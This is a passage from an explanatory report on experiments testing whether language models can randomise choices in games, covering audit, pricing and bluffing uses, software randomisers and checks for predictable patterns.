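In the prompt, Foster described a one-time decision, said that the players wouldn't meet again, and didn't tell the model to maximise its earnings. A player in that position who has a belief about her opponent doesn't need to mix, as Kadane and Larkey argued. With *k* = 8, Top is the better choice if Column plays Left more than one time in eight. As Column, the six models chose Left 17 per cent of the time on average. With a base prize of $10, a Row player who met one of them at random would therefore average about $22 from Top and $18 from Bottom.

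So each reply that chose Top was defensible. But an opponent who learns from other conversations what the same model tends to do may be able to exploit it. If Row always plays Top, Column can always play Right and earn 2*u* instead of the 1.5*u* it earns at equilibrium. Foster calculated such gains from recorded choices and did not test opponents who learn as they play.

This defence doesn't extend to the task with given probabilities, because that task had no opponent to predict. A model that never chooses a letter it was told to choose 10 per cent of the time has failed to follow its instructions. The evidence that models can't carry out a mixture unaided is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can't choose one.

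The models played for imaginary prizes, and it is unclear what would count as a real stake for them. Multiplying the base prize by ten moved a model's average choices by at most 4.4 percentage points. Some models may have recognised the experiment, since Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 42 per cent of its reasoning replies as Row when *k* = 4 and the base prize was $100. Haiku and Flash are among their makers' lighter models, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

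### Prices, audits and bargaining

Suppose a tax office asks a model to audit each return with a probability of 10 per cent and sends every return in a separate request. When the target in Foster's task was 10 per cent, five of the six models never chose the named option after reasoning, and Nemotron chose it 2 per cent of the time. The office would therefore audit almost nobody, even though the model had understood the instruction. With the random-number tool, the models chose the option between 7.5 and 11.7 per cent of the time.

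The office could go further and have ordinary software select one return in ten at random for the model to examine. The selection would then not depend on the model using the number. Foster recommends prescribing the mixture and supplying a randomising device whenever the right probabilities are known.

A shop may want to hold sales in a quarter of its weeks without customers knowing which. If a model picks the weeks and can see its past decisions, it may hold about the right number of sales but space them too evenly, as Gemma and Qwen did with their letters, so customers learn to wait for them. Other models might hold almost no sales. Here too, software should pick the weeks instead of the model.

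None of these experiments tested bargaining, but bluffing raises the same difficulty. In the simplified poker game, a model that was told to bluff with a third of its losing cards but never bluffed would lose its whole advantage if its opponent noticed. In real bargaining, the negotiator also has to work out the right proportion of bluffs, which is harder.

When the right mixture is unknown, a model can still help find it. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 opinion-poll questions. When it estimated the whole distribution of answers in one call, its error was less than half as large as when it answered separately in the role of 100 different people. A user can therefore ask the model for the probabilities and have a program draw from them, though they may be wrong.

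*Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) also uses a program to help choose the mixture. In one of the paper's methods, the model suggests replies to an opponent's likely moves, and the program adds the most common suggestion to a list and computes the equilibrium mixture over the list. Repeating these steps produced strategies that were harder to exploit than the ones the model chose directly. The experiments mainly used Llama 2, an old model, but dividing the work this way doesn't depend on which model makes the suggestions.

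Companies that let a model choose its own mixture should check what it does before they rely on it, as Foster advises. Checking overall frequencies is not enough, because Gemma would have passed that check at *k* = 2 with a score of exactly 50 per cent, even though its choice depended entirely on the order of the options. A useful check counts the choices separately for each wording and order, and tests whether one choice predicts the next. It should also compare separate copies of the model, because an opponent who has learned one copy's habits can use them against the others. Two copies of Haiku with the same prompt, both playing as Row at *k* = 8, made the same choice 90 per cent of the time without the tool and 52 per cent with it.
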